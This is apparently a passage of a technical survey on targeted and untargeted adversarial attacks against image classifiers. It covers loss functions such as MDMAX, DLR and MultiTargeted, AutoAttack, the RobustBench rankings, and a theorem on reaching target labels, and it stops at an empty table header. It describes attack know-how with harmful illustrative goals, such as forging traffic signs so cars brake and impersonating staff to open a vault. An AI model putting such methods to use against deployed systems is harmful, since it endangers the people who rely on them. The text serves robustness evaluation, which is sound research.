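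For those networks, untargeted attacks at 400 pixels needed about one-sixth of the MSE they needed at 64 pixels on Food-30, and less than one-twentieth on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images grow, which is true of the change per pixel value but not of the total L2 distance, because the number of values grew faster than the MSE fell. On Food-30, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a value fell from about 4.5 brightness steps out of 255 to about 1.9, while the L2 distance rose from roughly 2.0 to 5.2. With the same L2 limit at every resolution, the larger images would have been harder to attack.

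Comparing targeted and untargeted attacks at the same resolution avoids this problem, because $n$ cancels. The next table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE, with the square root of that ratio, which is the ratio of L2 distances, in parentheses. The "average" rows use success averaged over all target labels, and the "hardest" rows use the one label that was most difficult to reach.

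| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
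| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

An attacker who wants a particular label needs about 1.5 to 2 times the L2 distance, on average, of one who accepts any wrong label, and about 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this increase as modest. Their hardest case is milder than Carlini and Wagner's because they use one target label for the whole dataset, while Carlini and Wagner looked for the hardest label for each image. Still, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined every pair of source and target labels and found none for which attacks were practically impossible. In all these experiments the attacker had full access to the model, so the ratios may not hold for transfer attacks.

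The evidence that the gap shrinks as images get larger is weaker than the evidence that the gap is small. The average ratio falls steadily on Food-30, which gives the cleanest comparison because adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution. On VegSeed, the most robust network changes once, between 64 and 128 pixels. On ResynthDB, it is MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400, where the ratio jumps back up to 3.90. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregular values to numerical error, since the perturbations are extremely small at that resolution, but the change of network and defence could explain the jump just as well.

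The targeted and untargeted runs also differed in ways that might affect the ratio. The untargeted attacks used a step size tuned to keep the distortion low, but the targeted attacks used a fixed step size of 0.01, which may have made the targeted distances larger than necessary. The untargeted attacks also started only from images the network classified correctly, while the targeted attacks included some it already misclassified.

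They also point out that the difference between targeted and untargeted MSE, as opposed to the ratio, falls as resolution increases on all three datasets. Much of this fall comes from dividing by a larger $n$. In L2 distance, the difference shrinks from about 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but grows from about 1.7 to 3.3 on Food-30 and from about 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB.

### Why geometry might put every label within reach

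Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem under which the relative extra distance a targeted attack needs vanishes as $n$, the number of values in an image, grows. It relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. Every image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube of volume 1. If a set of points fills at least half of this cube, then the points farther than a distance $r$ from the set fill at most $e^{-\pi r^2}$ of it, however large $n$ is. This bound is 4.3% for $r = 1$ and less than one part in 200,000 for $r = 2$. These distances are small compared with the cube, whose opposite corners are about 111 apart for a 64×64-pixel colour image.

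A classifier divides the cube into decision regions, one for each label, and an untargeted attack only has to leave the true label's region. If that region fills less than half of the cube, everything outside it fills more than half, so moving a distance of $r$ is enough to leave it from nearly every starting point.

A single target label $t$ may have a region that fills only a small fraction of the cube, say at least $v$. The proof gets around this by enlarging the region in two stages:

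1. Add every point within a distance $r_0$ of the region, where $r_0$ is large enough that $e^{-\pi r_0^2} < v$. The enlarged region must now fill more than half of the cube. Otherwise the points left outside would fill at least half, and the original region, which is farther than $r_0$ from all of them, could fill at most $e^{-\pi r_0^2}$. But it fills at least $v$, which is more.
2. Add every point within a further distance $r$. Since the region from the previous step fills more than half of the cube, at most $e^{-\pi r^2}$ of the cube is still outside.

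A distance of $r + r_0$ is therefore enough to reach label $t$ from nearly everywhere, compared with $r$ for leaving the true label's region. The extra distance only has to be slightly more than

$$r_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/v)}{\pi}}.$$

The extra distance $r_0$ is about 1.04 if 30 labels each cover an equal share of the cube, and rises only to about 1.48 with 1,000 labels. It doesn't depend on $n$. The targeted attack needs $(1 + r_0/r)^2$ times the MSE of the untargeted attack. If the untargeted MSE stays at a fixed value $\gamma$, then $r = \sqrt{n\gamma}$ grows with $n$ and this ratio approaches 1. With 30 equal regions, the ratio would be 2.3 when $r = 2$ and 1.1 when $r = 20$.

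The result so far applies to points spread evenly over the cube, most of which look like random noise. To cover real images, the theorem assumes that the probability density of each class never exceeds some bound $M$. An even spread has density 1 everywhere, so a class can be at most $M$ times as concentrated. The target is then out of reach for at most a fraction $M e^{-\pi r^2}$ of the class's images.

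### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the lower limit $v$ on each region's volume stays the same as $n$ grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues justify this by arguing that an accurate classifier with a fixed number of labels has to give each label a non-negligible part of the cube. However, accuracy only constrains the classifier where real images occur. A classifier could assign almost all noise-like images to a single label and still be accurate on photographs, leaving the other labels very little volume. If a region's volume shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-an}$ for some positive $a$, then $r_0 = \sqrt{an/\pi}$ grows as fast as $r$. The MSE ratio then approaches $(1 + \sqrt{a/(\pi\gamma)})^2$ instead of 1, and this limit can be very large when the MSE $\gamma$ is small.

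The bound on density is even harder to justify, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' own measurements suggest. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They express the result as $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$, so the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$. On VegSeed, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 for images of 32 pixels per side and 2.91 for 96 pixels per side. It also rose with image size on the other datasets. Real images of a class thus fit into a part of the cube whose volume shrinks at least exponentially with $n$.

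If all of a class's probability lies inside a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$, its density must reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. The theorem's limit on the share of images out of reach, $M e^{-\pi n\gamma}$, is then at least $e^{n(\lambda - \pi\gamma)}$. The limit can be below 1 only if the MSE $\gamma$ is greater than $\lambda/\pi$, which is about 0.25 for the smallest VegSeed images. An MSE of 0.25 is enough to turn any image into a plain grey square. The attacks in the paper's experiments mostly needed between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, thousands of times less. In that range the limit is above 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out every image being out of reach.

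These volume estimates are rough. A class has too few images to fill out a box in thousands of dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. A box around these images might still leave out other images in the class. But 0.25 and $10^{-4}$ differ too much for a moderate error in the volumes to explain the theorem's failure.

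Even if both assumptions held, the theorem would only compare a distance sufficient for a targeted attack with one sufficient for an untargeted attack. The shortest untargeted attack on a real network may be much shorter than the guaranteed distance, so the measured ratio could stay well above 1. The steady fall on Food-30 is in the direction the theorem predicts, but the theorem can't explain it for images this concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

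### Goals between any label and one label

Many attackers would accept any of several wrong labels, but not every wrong label. The main example in *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) is an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly so that the cars behind hit them. The attacker alters speed-limit signs, and signs that end a speed limit, so that a car's classifier reads them as "stop", "no entry" or "no vehicles". A limit of no more than half the real one also works. A 20 km/h sign therefore has three useful target labels, while a 120 km/h sign has seven, because 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h also count.

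An untargeted success rate overstates this threat because it includes harmless errors, such as reading a 60 km/h sign as 80. The success rate for one target understates it because the attacker doesn't need "stop" in particular. Lin and colleagues instead count a success when the predicted label is in the set of labels that help the attacker. If $D_S$ is the set of test images from the classes that the attacker can alter, and $T_y$ is the set of useful targets for true label $y$, the success rate is

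$$G = \frac{1}{|D_S|}\sum_{x_i \in D_S} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i') \in T_{y_i}\big].$$

Group-based robustness is $1 - G$. An untargeted attack is the special case where $T_y$ contains every wrong label, and an ordinary targeted attack is the case where it contains only one.

A short calculation shows how quickly the threat grows between these extremes. Suppose a classifier has $K$ labels, some allowed perturbation can produce $r$ of the $K-1$ wrong ones for a given image, and the attacker's set contains $k$ wrong labels chosen at random. A perfect attack succeeds with probability

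$$1 - \binom{K-1-r}{k}\Big/\binom{K-1}{k}.$$

Lin and colleagues' traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB, has 43 labels. If an attack can force five of the 42 wrong labels on each image, its success rate is 12% for one random target and 62% when any label in a random set of seven counts. Real target sets aren't random. Speed-limit signs look alike, so an attack can probably change one into another speed limit more easily than into "no entry".

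Lin and colleagues tested whether the usual metrics could substitute for group-based robustness by adversarially training 100 copies of each of several architectures on GTSRB, once for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and once for an L2 budget of 0.5. The copies in each set of 100 differed only in their random starting weights. Within each set, group-based robustness mostly correlated weakly with clean accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness, with coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4. It also usually varied more from copy to copy than the other metrics did. Untargeted robustness would therefore have been a poor guide to which copy best resists the braking attack. The correlations could be stronger among more varied networks, because near-identical networks have similar scores on the usual metrics, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations.

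Group-based robustness also depends on which people are chosen as attackers and victims, and it varied widely across these choices on one face-recognition network. On the models tested this way, the single untargeted and targeted scores sometimes fell outside the whole range of group-based scores. For untargeted robustness, this can happen because the group measure covers only images of the chosen attackers, who may be easier or harder to disguise than people in general.

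Measuring group-based robustness raises the question of target selection again. An evaluator could run a separate targeted attack for every label in the set and count a success if any of them works, which is Carlini and Wagner's best case restricted to useful labels. This is thorough but slow. Running one attack on a random label from the set is fast but misses many successes. Lin and colleagues therefore designed loss functions that aim at the whole set $T$ in one run. A simplified version of one of them, which they call MDMAX, is

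$$\ell = \sum_{j \notin T} \max\Big(0,\; Z_j - \max_{t \in T} Z_t\Big).$$

Suppose the logits for a 60 km/h sign are 6.0 for "60", 5.2 for "80", 4.1 for "30" and 0.5 for "stop". An untargeted attack would tend toward "80", which is no use to the attacker. MDMAX takes the useful label with the highest logit, "30", and adds up how far it trails "60" and "80", which gives 1.9 + 1.1 = 3.0. If "stop" overtakes "30" during the attack, the loss switches to "stop". The other loss, MDMUL, multiplies the shortfalls of all the useful labels, so it also reaches its minimum as soon as one of them has the highest logit.

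On GTSRB, attacks with these losses succeeded 0.62 to 1.04 times as often as separate attacks on every label, in a third to a seventh of the time. Attacking one random label did worse in every case. On ImageNet, with target sets of 10 to 50 labels, attacks with these losses succeeded 7 to 42 times as often as an attack on one random label from the set. With 50 targets, they took about five seconds for a batch of ten images, compared with about 280 seconds for trying every label. Testing only one random target per image would have greatly underestimated the threat, even with a strong attack.

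Some goals also require several successes together. Lin and colleagues imagine a bank vault that opens only when a camera recognises three different members of staff. A success rate per image doesn't measure this, because three burglars who all pass as the same employee can't open the vault. The burglars also have to choose who impersonates whom before too many failed attempts set off an alarm. Lin and colleagues rank the pairs of burglar and employee by how far the employee's logit is below the highest logit, either before the attack or after one step of it. In tests with ImageNet classes in place of people, their most efficient method for an L2 budget needed 0.8% to 4.5% as many attempts as choosing pairs at random.

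A defender can use the same information. Lin and colleagues modified adversarial training to penalise only the errors that help the attacker, and not, for example, mistaking one burglar for another. For one choice of five burglars and five staff, this raised robustness against the vault attack from 0.25 to 0.89. The gains were smaller for three other choices. They point out that a network that never answers "stop" is safe from forged stop signs but also misses real ones, so they report clean accuracy on the target classes as well. Where robustness rose to 0.89, this accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the original defence and 0.97 for the original defence with one more round of training. The larger gap is only about two images, because the test set has 38 images of those five staff.

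### Putting a price on each error

Group-based robustness treats every label useful to the attacker as equally harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a matrix with a separate weight for each combination of true and predicted label. A matrix of zeros and ones can express goals like that of the traffic-sign attack. Zhang and Evans trained networks to resist, for example, any change from an animal to a vehicle, although Lin and colleagues later wrote that they had found no earlier defence designed for goals between forcing any wrong label and forcing one chosen label.

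Zhang and Evans also measure success with a mathematical certificate instead of running attacks. For each image and each target label they penalize, they calculate a guaranteed lower bound on how far the true label's logit stays above the target's under every allowed perturbation. If the bound is positive, no attack within the budget can reach that target. If it is negative, an attack may or may not exist, because the bound can be loose. Their error rates are therefore upper bounds on a perfect attacker's success rate, while the success rate of an actual attack is a lower bound on it.

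With a matrix of zeros and ones, the cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images, among the classes with any priced error, for which the certificate fails for at least one priced target. Zhang and Evans compare an existing method that trains for robustness against all errors with their own version, which penalises errors according to the matrix. They use an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10:

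| Error that counts | Trained against all errors | Trained with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 0 read as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: even digit read as any other | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The network trained against all errors was eleven times as exposed to a 4 becoming a 9 as to a 0 becoming a 2, although both are targeted errors at the same perturbation budget. Its overall robust error of 13.80% doesn't show this difference. Training with the matrix helped most when it penalized only a few errors. The gains come from not requiring robustness to the other errors, which carry no robustness penalty in the training objective, so a low score doesn't mean that the network resists attacks in general.

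When the prices vary, Zhang and Evans replace the error rate with a robust cost. Let $w_{y,t}$ be the price of reading true label $y$ as $t$. The cost is

$$\frac{1}{|D_S|}\sum_{x_i \in D_S}\;\sum_{t \ne y_i} w_{y_i,t}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{no certificate against } t\big].$$

Their example is a forger who makes the digits on cheques look larger. Reading digit $i$ as a larger digit $j$ has a cost of $(j-i)^2$, so turning a 1 into a 2 costs 1 and turning it into a 9 costs 64. Training with these costs reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947 per image, while the error on unaltered digits hardly changed (3.39% and 3.47%).

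The robust cost formula adds up the costs of all the target labels that the certificate fails to rule out, but an attacker can make the classifier give only one label at a time. If a 1 could become either a 2 or a 7, the robust cost is 1 + 36 = 37, while a single forgery could gain at most 36. A defence can also lower the sum by ruling out more targets even when the highest-cost one remains possible. Using only the highest cost for each image would fit a single attack better.

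Zhang and Evans chose the weights for different errors for illustration, because misclassifying digits and small photographs has no obvious security consequences. Their certificates were practical only for small networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained against all errors misclassified 31.80% of unaltered images, and those trained with a matrix of these weights misclassified about 25% to 32%.

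## Why are targeted attacks used to measure robust accuracy?

Evaluators also run targeted attacks when they don't care which wrong label the model outputs. They target one wrong label after another and count the image as an error if any of these attacks makes the model output any wrong label. The target only guides the search and the goal is still untargeted, so the result is an estimate of robust accuracy.

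Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call their version MultiTargeted and class it as an untargeted attack. Each PGD restart uses a new wrong label $t$ and maximizes $z_t - z_y$, the logit of $t$ minus that of the true label $y$. Carlini and Wagner's best case also searched over wrong labels, but to find the smallest change that works, whereas MultiTargeted keeps the budget fixed.

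### Why a direct search can miss an error

The cat photograph had logits of 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "lynx" and 0.3 for "truck". Suppose the attacker can alter it in only one way, by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and that the logits respond as follows:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = 5.0, \qquad z_{\text{lynx}} = 4.2 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} = 0.3 - 5\,\delta.$$

An untargeted attack might use gradient ascent to increase the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one. At the unaltered image, the highest wrong logit belongs to "lynx", so the attack increases $\delta$ until it reaches the limit of 1. The attack fails because "lynx" then has a logit of 4.7 and "cat" still has 5.0. At the other end of the range, $\delta = -1$, "truck" would have had 5.3. "Lynx" starts only 0.8 behind "cat" but gains so slowly that it would need a change of 1.6, which is outside the budget,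 while "truck" starts 4.7 behind and needs a change of only 0.94.

Random starting points help a little. The attack moves toward "truck" only if it starts below $\delta = -0.71$, where "truck" scores higher than "lynx", and about 15% of random starts do. Two starts find the error 27% of the time and ten starts 79%. Cross-entropy does better here because its gradient includes every label's slope, weighted by that label's probability. About 35% of random starts succeed with cross-entropy, though a start from the unaltered image still fails. Two targeted searches, one for each wrong label, always find the error, because $z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{cat}}$ rises toward $\delta = -1$ from every starting point.

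Gowal and colleagues give a similar example in which PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% of the time, and a harder one in which it succeeds 25% of the time. They also tested it on a million random linear classifiers with three labels, and it found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong labels were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more labels, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong labels were within reach. Few wrong labels are within reach when a classifier is good, so a direct search is most likely to overstate robustness for the most robust models.

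The reason the targeted searches never fail on a linear classifier comes from swapping two maxima:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{j \neq y}\,(z_j - z_y) \;=\; \max_{j \neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_j - z_y).$$

This equation holds for any classifier. A direct attack tries to solve the left side in one search, and MultiTargeted solves the right side with one search per wrong label. If the logits are linear in the input, each difference on the right is linear too, and following the gradient leads to its maximum over the allowed inputs, provided that the set of allowed inputs is convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, as L2 and L-infinity budgets do. The left side is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have more than one local maximum. In the cat example it has one at each end of the allowed range, and a search that starts on the wrong side reaches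 the lower one. Gowal and colleagues prove that with $K$ labels, $K-1$ restarts are enough for MultiTargeted to find the best possible attack on a linear classifier.

Deep networks are not linear, and a direct, untargeted search does better in some constructed cases. But adversarially trained networks tend to be almost linear close to an image, so MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong label in turn, should keep most of its advantage on them. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy was 44.51% after 180 restarts of ordinary PGD and 44.05% after 20 restarts of MultiTargeted for each of the nine wrong labels. Both attacks took 1,000 steps per restart, so they used the same amount of computation. On a second CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 53.70% with PGD and 53.07% with MultiTargeted. The differences are 46 and 63 images in 10,000,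 but more restarts of PGD had stopped helping, and a single restart per label lowered accuracy further than hundreds of untargeted restarts.

A half-point difference can matter when defences are close. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a variant that had extra denoising layers. The variant looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. They attribute this to the variant having fewer wrong labels that an attack can reach, which is when PGD misses the most adversarial examples.

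### Three losses

An attack also depends on the quantity it climbs. In terms of logits, the two usual losses are

$$\text{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{margin} = \max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y.$$

CE is the cross-entropy introduced earlier. The margin loss is the gap that the direct attack increased in the cat example. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so an attack that maximizes it directly increases the quantity that determines success.

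Both losses depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as on the saturated ballot networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. The margin loss still gives a usable gradient under ordinary rescaling, although Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could in principle mask it too.

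Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ for the logits in decreasing order. Then

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

For the cat photograph this is $-0.8/4.7$, or about −0.17. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. Because of the denominator, the loss is also higher when the runner-up is close to the true label and the third label is far behind, which pushes the search toward changing the prediction.

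The targeted version puts the chosen label in the numerator and changes the denominator:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

With the old denominator, the loss for the third-ranked label would be constant, so it couldn't guide a search for that label. In the cat example, "truck" ranks third, so its loss would be $-4.7/4.7 = -1$ until the order of the labels changed. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this. If a fourth label, "ship", has a logit of −0.5, the loss for "truck" is $-4.7/5.1$, or about −0.92, and it rises as the logit for "truck" gets closer to the logit for "cat". The old formula needs at least three labels and the new one at least four, so neither applies to a classifier with two.

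Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, Croce and Hein's version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for L2 budgets. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no loss is reliable on its own. Adding the margin loss to cross-entropy within one run of PGD lowered accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and adding DLR lowered it by 1.39.

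### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein blamed many inflated robustness claims on evaluators who had tuned their attacks badly. They therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack:

1. APGD with cross-entropy is an untargeted form of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step is twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
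2. APGD with targeted DLR runs the same procedure for nine wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps for each.
3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true label and a target, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine targets.
4. Square Attack is a query attack that changes square patches by random search, guided by the classifier's scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it merely by masking them.

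An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate a version that needs less compute, using two attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy made it misclassify 19 of them, and APGD with untargeted DLR made it misclassify one of the remaining 27, which left accuracy at 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left it at 58%.

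Each attack in this demonstration runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous one. This saves computation, but the result can't be converted into a targeted success rate, because the search stops on each image after one error without trying the other labels. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack gives an accuracy of 44.04%. The limits derived earlier imply that a perfect attack on random targets would succeed at least 6.2% of the time, and the true rate could be many times higher.

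The nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, these include every wrong label. On ImageNet, they are only nine of 999, so a label whose logit starts low but rises fast, like "truck" in the example, may never become a target. A search aimed at another label may still reach it by accident. Gowal and colleagues found that on ImageNet, targeting even just the two highest-scoring wrong labels gave a stronger attack than ordinary PGD, so the most useful targets are probably often near the top, but neither point shows that nine are enough.

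Targeted attacks are used partly because they can require less computation. The untargeted FAB attack needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which Croce and Hein considered too much computation for datasets with many labels. The targeted version needs only the boundary between two labels, regardless of how many labels the dataset has.

### How much the targets add

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of two of their attacks. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 networks, by between 0.4 and 12.5 points. Targeted FAB gave a lower accuracy than untargeted FAB for 29 of 32 networks. The targeted attacks had nine targets while the untargeted ones had five random restarts, so the targeted attacks had nearly twice as many steps. The extra steps may explain some of the improvement, though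 Gowal and colleagues found that targeted attacks had an advantage with equal computation.

The next table shows the effects of the loss and the targets separately for six defences. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly. The "reported" column gives the robust accuracy that each defence's developers claimed, and the middle three columns are all versions of APGD.

| Defence and dataset | Reported | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
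|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation training, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss in training, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 31.27 | 32.34 | 18.50 |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 33.38 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 27.6 |
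| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 89.75 | 90.57 | 88.50 |

For adversarial interpolation training, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by 22 points, and targeting each label in turn lowered it by another 12. An evaluator who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have thought this network much more robust than Mądry and colleagues', when it is probably less robust. For the network with a replacement loss, the change of loss accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, the untargeted DLR attack was slightly weaker than the cross-entropy attack, and the improvement came from using targets.

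Neither targeted attack helped much against k-winners-take-all. This defence's output jumps as the input changes, so gradients give poor directions for any target. Targeted FAB did not break any images, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, so AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% was much too high.

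On MNIST, the targeted attacks were mostly weaker than the untargeted ones, even though they had more steps. The targeted DLR attack left a higher accuracy than the untargeted one on six of nine networks, and targeted FAB did so on eight, by up to 2.31 points. Gowal and colleagues found the same on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43%. They measured how the gradients varied around test images and found that this network was far from linear. They argue that when there are many local peaks, it is better to use the computation on more starting points for a single loss. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions in AutoAttack anyway, because Square Attack was at least as strong as any of the others on all nine MNIST networks.

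The evaluation went back to untargeted losses for defences that behave randomly. FAB is designed to stop close to the decision boundary, and an image that is barely misclassified on one run may get its true label on the next. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the true label's probability after the first error, so the image is more likely to stay misclassified despite the randomness. On one such network, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR.

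AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without a random component, and for 13 of them it was more than 10 percentage points lower. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Targeted DLR was the most dependable individual attack. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every network, while cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one.

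### RobustBench and its current figures

A year before AutoAttack, Carlini and colleagues warned that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough to test a new defence. AutoAttack is a set of attacks with default settings, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues address this problem partly by restricting which defences may enter. A network must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often only mask gradients. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, and their tables of available models list the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which may be lower than AutoAttack's.

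The top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is from 2024. Its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images, and it has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. An ordinary network on the RobustBench list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

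The top of the ranking seems to have changed little since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended networks in this category, published from 2018 to 2024. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The absence of newer entries could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have stopped submitting.

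Attacks developed since AutoAttack have lowered some of its estimates of robust accuracy. The clearest case is MeanSparse, which adds an operator to a trained network to flatten small variations in its internal features. Adding it to the top CIFAR-10 network seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack then lowered the figure to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. The attack used APGD with BPDA, which takes gradients from an approximation of the defence, as Räber and colleagues' adaptive attack did.

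The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading network's accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but APGD with BPDA reduced it to 42.25%. The flattening had probably made the gradients that AutoAttack's white-box attacks use unreliable, and choosing a different target doesn't fix that. Bunzel still names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives its accuracy as 75.28%.

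AutoAttack's estimates have been more reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. According to RobustBench, MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000. Some evaluators now run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB because it was ineffective against the networks tested there.

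## What does a low targeted success rate show about a defence?

A low targeted success rate does not by itself show that a defence works. The attack may be producing wrong labels other than its target, or an untargeted attack might succeed easily within the same budget. The rate therefore means little without the accuracy under the same attack, and even that accuracy may not reveal a weakness to untargeted attacks.

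### Reading targeted success and accuracy together

If targeted success is high, the attacker controls the output and the defence has failed. Robust accuracy must then be low, so reporting it adds little. If targeted success and robust accuracy are both low, the defence has also failed, but the attacker can't choose which error the model makes. Any error is enough for someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, but not for a burglar who has to pass as a particular employee.

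Low targeted success with high accuracy is harder to interpret, since either a robust network or a weak attack could produce it. The evaluator can start by giving the attack more steps and new starting points. If accuracy keeps falling, the original search hadn't finished. The evaluator can also remove the perturbation budget, as described earlier. A working targeted attack should then reach every label the classifier ever gives, though an attack that passes this check may still be too weak at small budgets.

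Even a good attack on random targets shows only how hard those targets are to reach. The evaluator also has to run an untargeted attack with the original budget, or one search for each wrong label. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran both random-target and untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks that they had trained for an L-infinity budget of 4/255. One used adversarial training and one added layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. The third used their own method, which penalises the network if its loss is far from linear near a training image. The figures are percentages of the first 1,000 test images:

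| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
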